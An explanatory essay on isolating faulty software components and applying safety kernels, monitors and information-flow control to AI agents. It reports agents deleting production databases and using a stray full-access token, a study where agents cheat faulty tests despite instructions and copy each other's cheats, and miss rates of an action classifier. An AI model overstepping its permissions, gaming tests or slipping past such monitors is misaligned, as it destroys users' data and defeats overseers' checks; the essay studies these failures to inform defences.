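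"Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation" (1993) proposed a boundary that is faster to cross than the one between separate address spaces. It suits components that communicate often, such as a database and an add-on that calculates the areas of shapes. The two share an address space, but the add-on gets its own segment, a block of memory whose addresses all begin with the same digits. A tool rewrites the add-on's machine code, inserting two instructions before each write or jump whose destination it cannot check in advance. The first erases the leading digits of the address, and the second fills in the digits of the add-on's segment. If that segment's addresses begin with 12 and a bug makes the add-on write to 57003A10, the write goes to 12003A10 instead. A simple algorithm can check that the finished code contains these instructions, so the database's owner doesn't have to trust whoever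 produced it.

The extra instructions slowed test programs by 4% on average. A call across the boundary took 1.1 microseconds on one machine, less than a tenth of the time any existing system needed for a call between address spaces. These figures imply that the software boundary takes less total time whenever the add-on runs for less than about 250 microseconds between calls.

The stray write in the example corrupts the add-on's own data without raising an error. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a version that checks the leading digits of the address and stops the add-on if they are wrong, but this takes four instructions instead of two.

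Boundaries have become faster to cross since then. Burtsev, Narayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Operating Systems Towards Secure Kernel-Driver Interfaces*, report that recent Intel processors can switch between protected areas of memory with an instruction that takes 20 to 26 cycles, although a complete crossing takes longer. A programming language can also provide the boundary. Levy, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Writing a Kernel in Rust*, describe a kernel they wrote for small devices in Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Besides the language's core library, they had to trust fewer than 1,000 of the kernel's 6,000 lines to handle memory correctly without the compiler's help.

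### Isolated device drivers

*Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* (Swift, Bershad and Levy, 2003) attributes 85% of recently reported Windows XP failures to drivers. Drivers run inside the kernel, where one stray write can crash the machine, and many driver programmers know the kernel less well than its developers do. Swift and colleagues developed Nooks, a layer that isolates existing Linux drivers, mostly without changes to their code.

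Under Nooks, a driver can read all of the kernel's memory but write only to its own. When the driver needs to change a kernel record, such as the description of a network packet, Nooks gives it a copy, checks the result where possible and updates the original. Nooks also keeps a list of everything the driver is using. If the driver tries to write outside its own memory, makes an invalid request or takes too many resources, Nooks can stop it, release everything on the list and reload the driver while most applications continue to run.

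The researchers tested Nooks on five kernel components: a sound driver, two network drivers, a file system and a web server. In each of 400 trials per component, they inserted five random errors that imitated common programming mistakes, then ran the same faulty code with and without Nooks. Linux crashed 317 times without Nooks and four times with it. Failures that broke the component but left the system running, such as a network card that no longer sent anything, fell less, from 512 to 212. Counting both kinds, Nooks prevented about three quarters of the failures. Random errors may differ from the bugs in real drivers, but Nooks also recovered from every common bug the researchers introduced by hand.

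The slowdown depends on how often calls cross the boundary. Playing music took only 150 crossings per second and was not measurably slower. Network throughput fell by just under 10%, and compiling Linux on the isolated file system took about 25% longer. The web server, which crossed the boundary 61,000 times per second, delivered about 6,000 pages per second instead of 15,000.

### Checking a program before it runs

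Linux also lets users load small programs into the running kernel through a facility called eBPF, for example to count network packets or discard unwanted ones. A bad memory access in such a program could crash the machine, so a part of the kernel called the verifier examines the program first and rejects it unless it can establish that the program is safe.

The verifier follows the paths through the program without running it and tracks the range of values each variable could have. If a program uses one byte of a packet to look up an entry in a table of 64, the verifier rejects it, because a byte can be anything from 0 to 255. If the programmer adds a line that exits when the byte is 64 or more, the remaining range is 0 to 63 and the lookup is safe. The verifier must also establish that the program will finish. Twenty yes-or-no branches in a row can produce over a million paths, so the verifier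 skips any path that starts from a state it has already found safe, and it rejects programs that still take too long to analyze.

An accepted program runs at nearly full speed because most of the checking happens beforehand. However, programmers have to rewrite safe programs that the verifier cannot verify. In the terms used for oracles, the verifier is meant to be sound but is incomplete. It is also complicated, and its bugs have sometimes let unsafe programs through. Even a perfect verifier would check only that a program is safe, so it could accept one that discards the wrong packets.

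### Limiting how many users a failure reaches

Companies can divide a large service into cells, complete copies that each serve a fixed group of customers. If 100,000 customers are split evenly among 20 cells, a malformed file that crashes every server in one cell affects at most 5,000 customers.

Cells don't always reduce total harm. If each cell breaks down as often as the undivided service did, customers lose as many hours of service as before, spread over 20 small outages instead of one large one. The total falls when something that used to stop the whole service, such as the malformed file, stops only one cell. Cells don't protect against a bad update that engineers install everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike did on millions of separate machines.

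Overlapping groups of servers can confine a failure further. If a company divides eight servers into four fixed pairs, a customer whose requests crash both servers in a pair takes a quarter of all customers offline. If each customer is instead assigned two of the eight at random, there are 28 possible pairs, so only about one customer in 28 loses both servers. Another 43% lose one server and can continue with the other if it can handle the extra load.

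Cells also need more spare capacity, because one cell's idle capacity cannot serve another cell's requests. Suppose each of 20 cells handles 100 requests at a time on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A margin of three standard deviations requires capacity for 130 requests per cell, or 2,600 in total. A single pool with the same margin would need capacity for only about 2,130 if the loads varied independently.

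### Four premises

Isolation protects the rest of a system if faults show up as attempts to cross the boundary, software can check the traffic allowed across, a restart clears the fault, and neighboring components fail independently. Even for device drivers, none of these conditions holds completely.

A driver can fail without crossing any boundary. Swift and colleagues give the example of a driver that delivers a network packet one byte short. The driver writes only where it is allowed to, so Nooks does not detect the failure.

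An isolated component can also do damage through the data it is allowed to send. Burtsev and colleagues point out that Linux's record of a network packet includes the position where the packet's data ends. If an isolated driver accidentally sets this value too high, the driver is unaffected, but the kernel may later use the value and access memory outside the packet. Software can catch the error only if somebody has specified which values are valid. A narrower interface reduces the number of fields that need such rules. In one network driver, the function that sends packets uses just 20 of the record's 66 fields, so the kernel could avoid sharing the other 46.

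Restarts worked well for the sound and network drivers, which can start afresh, but badly for the file system. After 90% of the file system's restarts, some files or directories on the disk were lost or corrupt. Saving pending changes before the restart cut this to 10%. Nooks's recovery program also needs a working disk driver and file system, so a failure in either could prevent recovery.

### Agents that destroy data

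An agent can run in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer. If it deletes every file there, the operator can discard the machine and start another. The operator can also give the agent narrow permissions, such as reading a customer database without changing it, and credentials that work only on test systems. These measures carry over to language models almost unchanged, because a database checks a request the same way whether a person, a script or a model produced it. The eBPF verifier also checks a program the same way regardless of who wrote it. But these measures don't stop an agent from misusing the permissions it has.

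In February 2026, the coding agent Claude Code deleted the live database of an online course platform using permissions its user had given it, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026). He was using the agent to set up a new website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a state file. The agent had advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

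He had also changed computers and left the state file behind. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began creating everything again. He stopped it, asked the agent to delete the duplicates, and copied the old files across for comparison. The agent put the old state file into use without his noticing, then proposed a Terraform command that deletes everything listed in it. He thought this sounded reasonable and let it run. The command deleted the platform's servers, network and database, which held two and a half years of coursework.

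The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan himself and keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. He told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, that he hoped others would learn from his mistakes.

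Two months later, an agent used by PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted a live database. Its hosting company, Railway, describes the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token, a stored key that programs use in place of a password, and used it to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to the customer's entire account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project or environment. A token limited to the test environment could not have deleted the live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder's complaint that the backups were on the same volume as the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours.

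Railway recovered the data. People who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the API the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reported a more recent incident, in which an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. We can't tell from published cases how often agents destroy data, because nobody counts the sessions that end well or the losses that companies keep quiet. But in both well-documented cases, ordinary isolation would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller.

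### A fault that leaves through the permitted channel

Better permissions cannot help when the problem is in the output the agent is supposed to produce. For example, a hotel chain might ask a coding agent to fix a bug that stops guests from changing a reservation after midnight in its booking program. The agent works in a perfect sandbox, an isolated environment with a copy of the code, no network connection and no credentials. Only a text file of proposed changes, called a patch, can leave the sandbox.

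The agent's twelve-line patch fixes the problem, but one line compares a time in the hotel's time zone with a time in universal time. The company's test server is set to universal time, where the two agree, so every test passes. A reviewer finds the patch sensible and accepts it, and the company installs it. Late in the evening, hotels in distant time zones begin to release rooms that guests have already paid for.

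The sandbox worked as intended. The agent never tried to cross the boundary, and the patch was what the company had asked it to send out. Once installed, the patch ran with all the permissions of the booking program, which the agent never had. Replacing the sandbox with a new one would not have removed the fault, which was now in the installed patch.

Code with faults of this kind reaches reviewers. Nolan quotes an executive at CodeRabbit, a company that reviews code, about an AI assistant's code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's systems. He said it might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the live database. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people rely on AI so much that they stop reviewing code altogether.

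To see how much depends on that review, suppose agents write 1,000 patches a month, 2% are subtly wrong, and tests catch 70% of those, leaving six bad patches. However strong the sandbox is, two of the six reach users each month if reviewers catch two thirds of them, and all six do if reviewers stop reading.

The company can add more isolation after the agent writes the patch, by installing it at one hotel first or running the booking program in cells. Each new boundary must still let some actions through, because a booking program has to be able to release rooms. The company could also restrict what the agent may produce. If the agent only chooses among five prepared replies, a program can fully check its output, but such an agent can't repair software. Most drivers need only a narrow interface, so they are easier to confine than a coding agent, which is useful because it can write almost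 anything.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Copies of one model share its errors, which casts doubt on the premise that neighboring components fail separately. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that agents can also pick up misbehavior from each other's work. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each one beforehand. They involved six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent again in each round.

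Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, whose expected answer was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In the team experiments, agents could usually open a record of their teammates' code, often with each entry marked as accepted or rejected.

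When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round for teams whose record was still empty. Vaid found that the difference was explained by a single line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would count as accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

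The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, and if one agent cheats on a problem, the next is likely to cheat on it even without seeing the first one cheat. Later experiments avoided this by planting the cheat. One planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

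The next table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no statement about acceptance | 6% |
| Empty record, with a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Accepted cheat | 96% |
| Accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
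| Cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| Accepted cheat and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| Unlabeled cheat and the same kind of warning | 20% |
| Unlabeled cheat and two warnings | 2.5% |

The labels mattered even when the code was identical, which suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission. Permission cannot be the whole explanation, because many agents also copied rejected cheats. Agents can also learn from a cheat how to pass a test that is impossible to pass honestly.

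Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study larger groups. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

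The planted cheater cannot have started all of the cheating. About 21 of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted in each network cheated (11%), but only six agents could see the planted cheat. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. Agents can thus start cheating because honest work keeps failing, even if nobody has shown them how, which may explain some of the remaining cases.

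Every task in the study was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, and the ranking of models may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Outside the laboratory, The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. Their platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent proofs there. Such spread is harder to measure in real incidents than in the laboratory. In one incident, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes, the agents that found a message board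 about cheating were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### What limits the spread

Starting with a fresh agent removes most of the effect of having seen an accepted cheat. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A restart does not lower the 32% baseline, which comes from the model and its instructions, and it does not help if the new agent reads the same shared library. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the carry-over also depends on the setting.

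An operator can limit the spread of cheating by reducing the number of agents that read each piece of work or the chance that each one copies a cheat. In a simple model, if k agents read each piece of work and each copies a cheat with probability q, one cheat leads to k × q copies in the next round on average. Cheating grows while this number is above one, so with six readers, q has to fall below about 17%. The table's 34% for cheats that a reviewer had judged gives about two copies per cheat, so cheating would keep growing even though the reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. For an unlabeled cheat, one warning gives 1.2 copies and two warnings give 0.15. The model overstates the growth when the same agents read several cheats, but it agrees with the direction of the network results, where warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

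A warning in the team chat was much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, and a note in the record made almost no difference. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the team before it is accepted. Removing rejected cheats from the record might work even better, because agents could not see and copy them, but Vaid has not tested this.

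Operators can also reduce k by dividing agents into small teams with separate records, as companies divide customers into cells. Each team would then miss the other teams' good solutions as well as their bad ones. As a compromise, operators can let teams share only work that has passed independent checks, although a subtly wrong patch could still pass.

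## Safety kernels: enforcing a few rules outside the component

A sandbox can keep an agent away from systems it doesn't need, but an agent that pays invoices needs access to money. A safety kernel limits what a component can do with the access it has. It is a small, verified part of the system that every dangerous action must pass through, and it blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule. For example, it might reject every payment above $2,000, whatever reason the agent gives.

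A safety kernel enforces a few rules and does little else. The Linux kernel also stands between programs and the hardware, but it does thousands of jobs and is far too large for anyone to verify completely. A content filter estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, so it blocks some harmless texts and lets some harmful ones through, whereas a safety kernel applies a yes-or-no rule to facts such as an amount of money. A human reviewer can judge whether a payment makes sense, which a safety kernel can't, but reviewers get tired and can be persuaded to approve payments they should reject.

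### Rushby's argument

Computer scientists first built such kernels to protect classified information. A security kernel is designed to stop users with a low clearance from reading secret files, even if an adversary wrote the other software on the machine. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether the same structure could prevent accidents. He concluded that it can guarantee that certain "faults of commission" will not occur. These are wrong actions, such as giving two crossing roads a green light at the same time, rather than failures to act.

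The guarantee holds only if every action that could break the rule passes through the kernel. If a program can also switch the traffic lights through a maintenance port, the kernel cannot stop it from breaking the rule that way.

The rule must also be expressible in terms of what the kernel controls. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, states this as a condition on the rule's variables. For example, a kernel that operates the lights can guarantee that it never commands green in two conflicting directions, but not that no driver runs a red light.

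Finally, the kernel has to be small enough to verify. Engineers must show that the rule P holds after every possible sequence of operations, inside or outside the kernel, which Ammann writes as

∀α ∈ op* : P(α)

A proof by induction covers all of the infinitely many sequences by showing that P holds at the start, that each kernel operation preserves P, and that no outside operation can change the variables in P. Ammann's traffic-light kernel has only seven operations to check, whereas the source code of a whole traffic-light controller could exceed ten megabytes.

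The proof requires no assumptions about the software outside the kernel, so it also applies if that software is a language model. However, it does not cover failures to act. The kernel can prevent a wrong green light, but the program outside it may never request a green light at all.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by observing a program's steps and stopping the program before it breaks a rule. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, and nothing later in the run can undo a violation. Each violation must also occur at a definite step, so that the monitor can intervene in time. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties because they require that some bad thing never happens.

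One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. In another example, a seller who has taken a customer's money may do nothing except deliver the service. The monitor can block every other action, but it cannot make the seller deliver, and a seller who stops has broken no rule. A program that does nothing satisfies many safety properties, so a proof that a kernel enforces its rules doesn't show that the system is useful.

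A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds is a safety property, because nothing can undo an eleven-second wait. But a monitor cannot enforce this rule by stopping the program, because the clock keeps running. It can enforce a limit on the program's steps instead, because stopping the program also stops the step count.

Monitors also cannot exactly enforce a rule against leaking information. Whether a published figure reveals a secret depends on what the program would have published if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the program has read a secret file. This prevents messages from leaking the secret but also blocks harmless ones.

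Even a simple rule needs complete definitions. The ban on messages works only if the monitor detects every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

### A surgical device, a reactor and a traffic light

In *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, Knight and Wika (1994) tried the idea on an experimental device for brain surgery. Six superconducting electromagnets move a small magnet through the patient's brain while X-ray cameras track it. Knight and Wika identified 42 safety rules for the device. For example, if the magnet moves faster than 2 millimeters per second, the current in the electromagnets must go to zero. An X-ray source must be off for at least 0.2 seconds before it comes on again, and the total dose during an operation must stay below 100 millirem.

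They found 43 rules for their university's research reactor, and the two sets of rules were similar in form even though the machines were different. They sorted the rules into twelve categories and designed a prototype kernel to enforce the six categories most closely tied to the devices that could cause an accident. Enforcing the rest would have brought smaller benefits and made the kernel more expensive and harder to assure.

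Some of these rules require the kernel to take actions as well as block them. For example, it has to cut the current itself if the magnet moves too fast. One reactor rule requires the position of a control rod to be adjusted at least once per second. If the main program fails, the kernel can meet that deadline only if it can adjust the rod itself, and engineers then have to verify that part of the kernel too.

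*A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) describes a kernel designed to work alongside software that is unreliable "or at least of unknown properties". A company that deploys a language model is also working with software of this kind. Wika's dissertation, *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* (1995), reports that a program could generate the kernel's source code from a written list of rules. This work showed that such kernels are feasible, but it did not measure how many accidents they prevent.

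Ammann's traffic-light kernel enforces four rules. At least one of any two conflicting lights must be red. A light can leave red only after the conflicting lights have been red long enough for cars to clear the intersection. A yellow light must last for a set time, and the lights must flash for a minimum period after an error. Ammann left out a minimum length for green lights because an ambulance sometimes needs to cut one short, and a safety kernel shouldn't enforce a rule that people have good reasons to break.

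Traffic lights already had a hardware monitor, but it had to apply the same limits at every intersection. It accepted any combined yellow and all-red period longer than 2.6 seconds. If an engineer specified six seconds for a wide intersection and the controller allowed only five, the kernel would react but the hardware monitor would not. The hardware monitor could detect a short circuit that lit two green lights even though the commands were correct, a fault the kernel could not prevent.

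Ammann also examined a published controller that could turn a light from green straight to red, a fault other researchers had found. The kernel would block that step even if nobody had found the fault. However, a controller that left every light red forever would satisfy all four rules, and drivers tired of waiting may cause accidents.

The proof covers only the kernel's specification. Ammann derived the program from it informally, and the published excerpt swaps the definitions of two data types. A compiler would reject this mistake but might not reject a subtler one, such as a wrong comparison. The guarantee therefore depends on how carefully engineers check the finished code.

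### Switching to a simpler controller

Blocking a command is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and a car that receives no further commands keeps moving. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed an alternative called the Simplex architecture. A complex, untrusted controller normally runs the system, and a monitor hands control to a simple, trusted controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable.

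Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM has published a practice for using it in aircraft. Some F-16 fighters have a related system that takes control and makes the plane climb when it predicts that the plane is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has lost consciousness.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose an untrusted program is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle. The trusted controller does nothing but brake, at 5 m/s², and takes half a second to respond. The distance the car needs to stop is

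v × t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

The monitor must therefore switch while the obstacle is at least 50 meters away. If it checks the distance ten times a second, the car can travel another two meters between checks, so the threshold has to be 52 meters.

Even this may be too short, because the calculation assumes the car holds a steady speed during the half-second delay. If the untrusted program accelerates at 3 m/s² in that time, the car reaches 21.5 m/s and needs 56.6 meters in total. On a wet road that halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², a car at a steady 20 m/s needs 90 meters. Engineers have to set the threshold for the worst behavior and road conditions they want to cover, but a cautious threshold makes the car brake more often in situations the untrusted program would have handled well.

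The monitor and the trusted controller must also keep working when the untrusted controller fails. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) advises against having the same software task perform an action and monitor it, because a task that gets the action wrong will probably get the monitoring wrong too. An agent that checks its own payments has the same problem.

### A payment agent

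Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers' invoices. A kernel between the agent and the bank allows a payment only if it is at most $2,000, goes to one of 40 approved account numbers, and keeps the day's total at or below $10,000. Without the daily limit, the agent could make a hundred payments of $2,000 each.

| What could go wrong | Does the kernel prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A payment of more than $2,000 | Yes |
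| A payment to an unapproved account | Yes |
| Payments of more than $10,000 in a day | Yes |
| A payment of $1,900 instead of $190 | No, both are below the limit |
| A payment for goods that never arrived | No, unless the kernel has reliable delivery records |
| Two payments for the same invoice | Only if the kernel keeps a reliable list of paid invoices |
| A missed due date | No, the kernel cannot make the agent pay |
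| A false statement in an email to a supplier | No, the rules cover only payments |

If the agent goes completely wrong, it can still pay out $10,000 a day, or $30,000 over a three-day weekend. The limits give the company time to notice the problem, but someone has to monitor the payments.

The guarantees in the table also depend on how the kernel is implemented. Suppose the day's total is $9,000 and the agent sends two requests for $900 at the same moment. If the kernel checks both before it records either, it will approve both and the total will reach $10,800. The kernel must therefore check and record each payment as a single step. The agent must also be unable to edit the list of approved accounts.

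The agent also must not have another route to the bank. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token it had found while working on something else. If a payment agent could find the bank password in an old settings file, it could pay anyone any amount, so the kernel should hold the only copy of the password.

What a kernel can enforce also depends on where in the system it applies its rule. The agent that deleted Grigorev's course platform used a single Terraform command, with the list of things to delete in a separate file. A kernel that checked only the command's text would have had to ban the command altogether. A kernel at the cloud provider's interface, where each deletion arrives as a separate request, could have protected the live database and still let the agent remove the duplicates.

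### Tracking where data came from

The payment rules above don't depend on why the agent makes a payment. It might pay a supplier because its user asked it to, or because it followed an instruction in somebody's email. Several recent systems track where data came from and allow a consequential tool call only if trusted data led to it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each piece of data. One label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and another lists who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data becomes untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Before each consequential tool call, ordinary program code compares the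 labels with the rule for that tool.

Once a language model has read an untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards has to count as untrusted, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced which parts of the output. FIDES avoids much of this problem by storing the email under a variable name and showing the planning model only the name. If the planning model needs a fact from the email, it can query a separate model that has no tools, and FIDES also stores the answer under a variable name.

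Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) separates the plan from the data more strictly. A model first writes the whole plan as a short program, using only the user's request (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Another program then runs the plan, records the source and permitted readers of every value, and checks a rule before each tool call. An email can change a value in the plan, such as a meeting time, but cannot add a step.

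CaMeL works without access to the model's internals, so deployers of hosted models can use it too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that the restricted form of Python used for CaMeL's plans still has features that make it hard to prove in advance what a program will do.

CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, nevertheless examines every path through a plan before any tool runs. This lets it test rules that Schneider's monitors cannot enforce, such as a rule that the agent must eventually resolve or escalate every security incident it records. In a test, CaMeLoT rejected all seven faulty plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL could not express them, so the gap was expected. The check also proves only that the plan contains the required step, and the tool may still fail when the agent calls it.

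### What the tracking costs

These systems block many legitimate tasks. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was trying to interfere.

| Tasks | Simple agent, no rules | Simple agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
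| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The paper emphasizes that FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks on average than the simple agent under the same rules. But a company deciding whether to adopt the rules would compare FIDES with an agent that has no rules. In that comparison, the share of tasks completed falls from 84% to 50%, averaged over the four groups.

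Better models reduce the loss. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over the simple agent grew to 16 points. Some of the loss would remain even with a perfect model, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

Later systems show similar losses in task completion. *SPA* (2026) reports that turning on its rules cut task completion from 53% to 29%, and that a rule check stopped about 53% of runs. In experiments by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The rules caused only some of the failures, because in 22 of them the plan would not have done what the user wanted even without the rules.

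*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) argues that such comparisons are biased against the rules. An agent without them normally has to ask a person before every consequential action, so its high score depends on unlimited human help. With o3-mini, an agent that had to ask each time completed 24.3% of the tasks without needing any approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and the paper's new system, Prudentia, 59.1%.

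Prudentia does better partly because its model knows the rules and can take them into account when planning. It can also ask a person to approve a source of data once instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks for the agent, one approval replaces ten. This saves time, but if the person misjudges the email, all ten actions can go wrong.

The argument by Kolluri and colleagues is convincing for companies that would otherwise have people approve every step. It is weaker for companies that let their agents run unsupervised, because their agents would complete fewer tasks, and greater safety has to justify that loss.

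*APPA* (2026) tries to recover some of the blocked tasks by offering the agent a permitted way to continue. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of its tasks, and none of the attacks in 1,320 protected trials succeeded. By the 3/n rule, this gives an upper limit of about 0.23% on the success rate of attacks like those in the test. The paper also offers proofs of some properties, which don't depend on the number of trials but assume that the labels and rules are correct.

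Restrictive labels also tend to spread during long jobs. If an agent reads a salary file and then books a meeting room, the booking is labeled sensitive too. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in teams of agents and found that dividing work among more agents kept more of it free of restrictive labels, especially when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries. But linking every pair of agents directly takes 10 connections for a team of five and 190 for a team of twenty, and each connection needs monitoring.

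No arrangement of agents entirely stopped restrictive labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a safe way to remove them. The simulation used no language models and assumed that an agent never loses a restrictive label. Real systems could reduce the spread by starting a fresh agent for each job, as long as it doesn't inherit the old agent's notes.

### Harm in the meaning of text

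Tracking data does not catch ordinary mistakes by the model. Kolluri and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover invented facts or misunderstood tasks. Costa and colleagues describe an agent whose job was to change a user's password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent judged one transaction suspicious because the amount was large, without reading any of the descriptions, and changed the password. This broke no rule, and the benchmark counted it as a success, but the transaction might have been legitimate, such as a rent payment.

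The problem is worse when the text itself can do harm. Suppose an agent at a pharmacy tells a patient to take 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 5. A kernel can check that the message goes to the right person through the right channel and contains only data the patient may read, and still let the error through, because the harm depends on what the message means and on facts about the patient.

The pharmacy could have the agent enter the dose in a separate field, and a kernel could reject anything above the maximum for that drug. This would stop the 50-milligram error. But if the agent could still add a sentence of its own, it might write "take ten of these", and the patient would take ten times the dose even though the field was correct. To prevent this, the pharmacy would have to send only fixed wording, which would remove most of the reason for using a language model.

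A safety kernel needs a precise rule to enforce, but some harmful text contains no single fact that a rule could test. For example, nobody has written a precise rule that separates encouragement from the flattery GPT-4o produced after its April 2025 update, or a fair summary of a lease from a misleading one.

### What a classifier adds

A classifier can check conditions that no fixed rule can express, such as whether an action fits what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that replaces most requests for human approval in the company's coding agent. Fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing code inside the project, and a language model checks the rest. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into approving an action.

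The check has a quick stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite their history.

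Suppose an agent makes a million tool calls, of which 100 are dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would stop 83 of the dangerous calls and let 17 through. It would also block about 4,000 harmless calls, so only about 2% of its blocks would be justified. These false blocks are tolerable if the agent can usually find another way to do the job, but it may also find a dangerous way that the classifier misses. If each of three dangerous attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43%. The product therefore stops and asks a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

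Human reviewers may catch far fewer dangerous commands than an automated classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

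The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose database was at risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. But these reasons don't easily explain such a large difference. Users of the product approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that people review more carefully when they make fewer, larger decisions.

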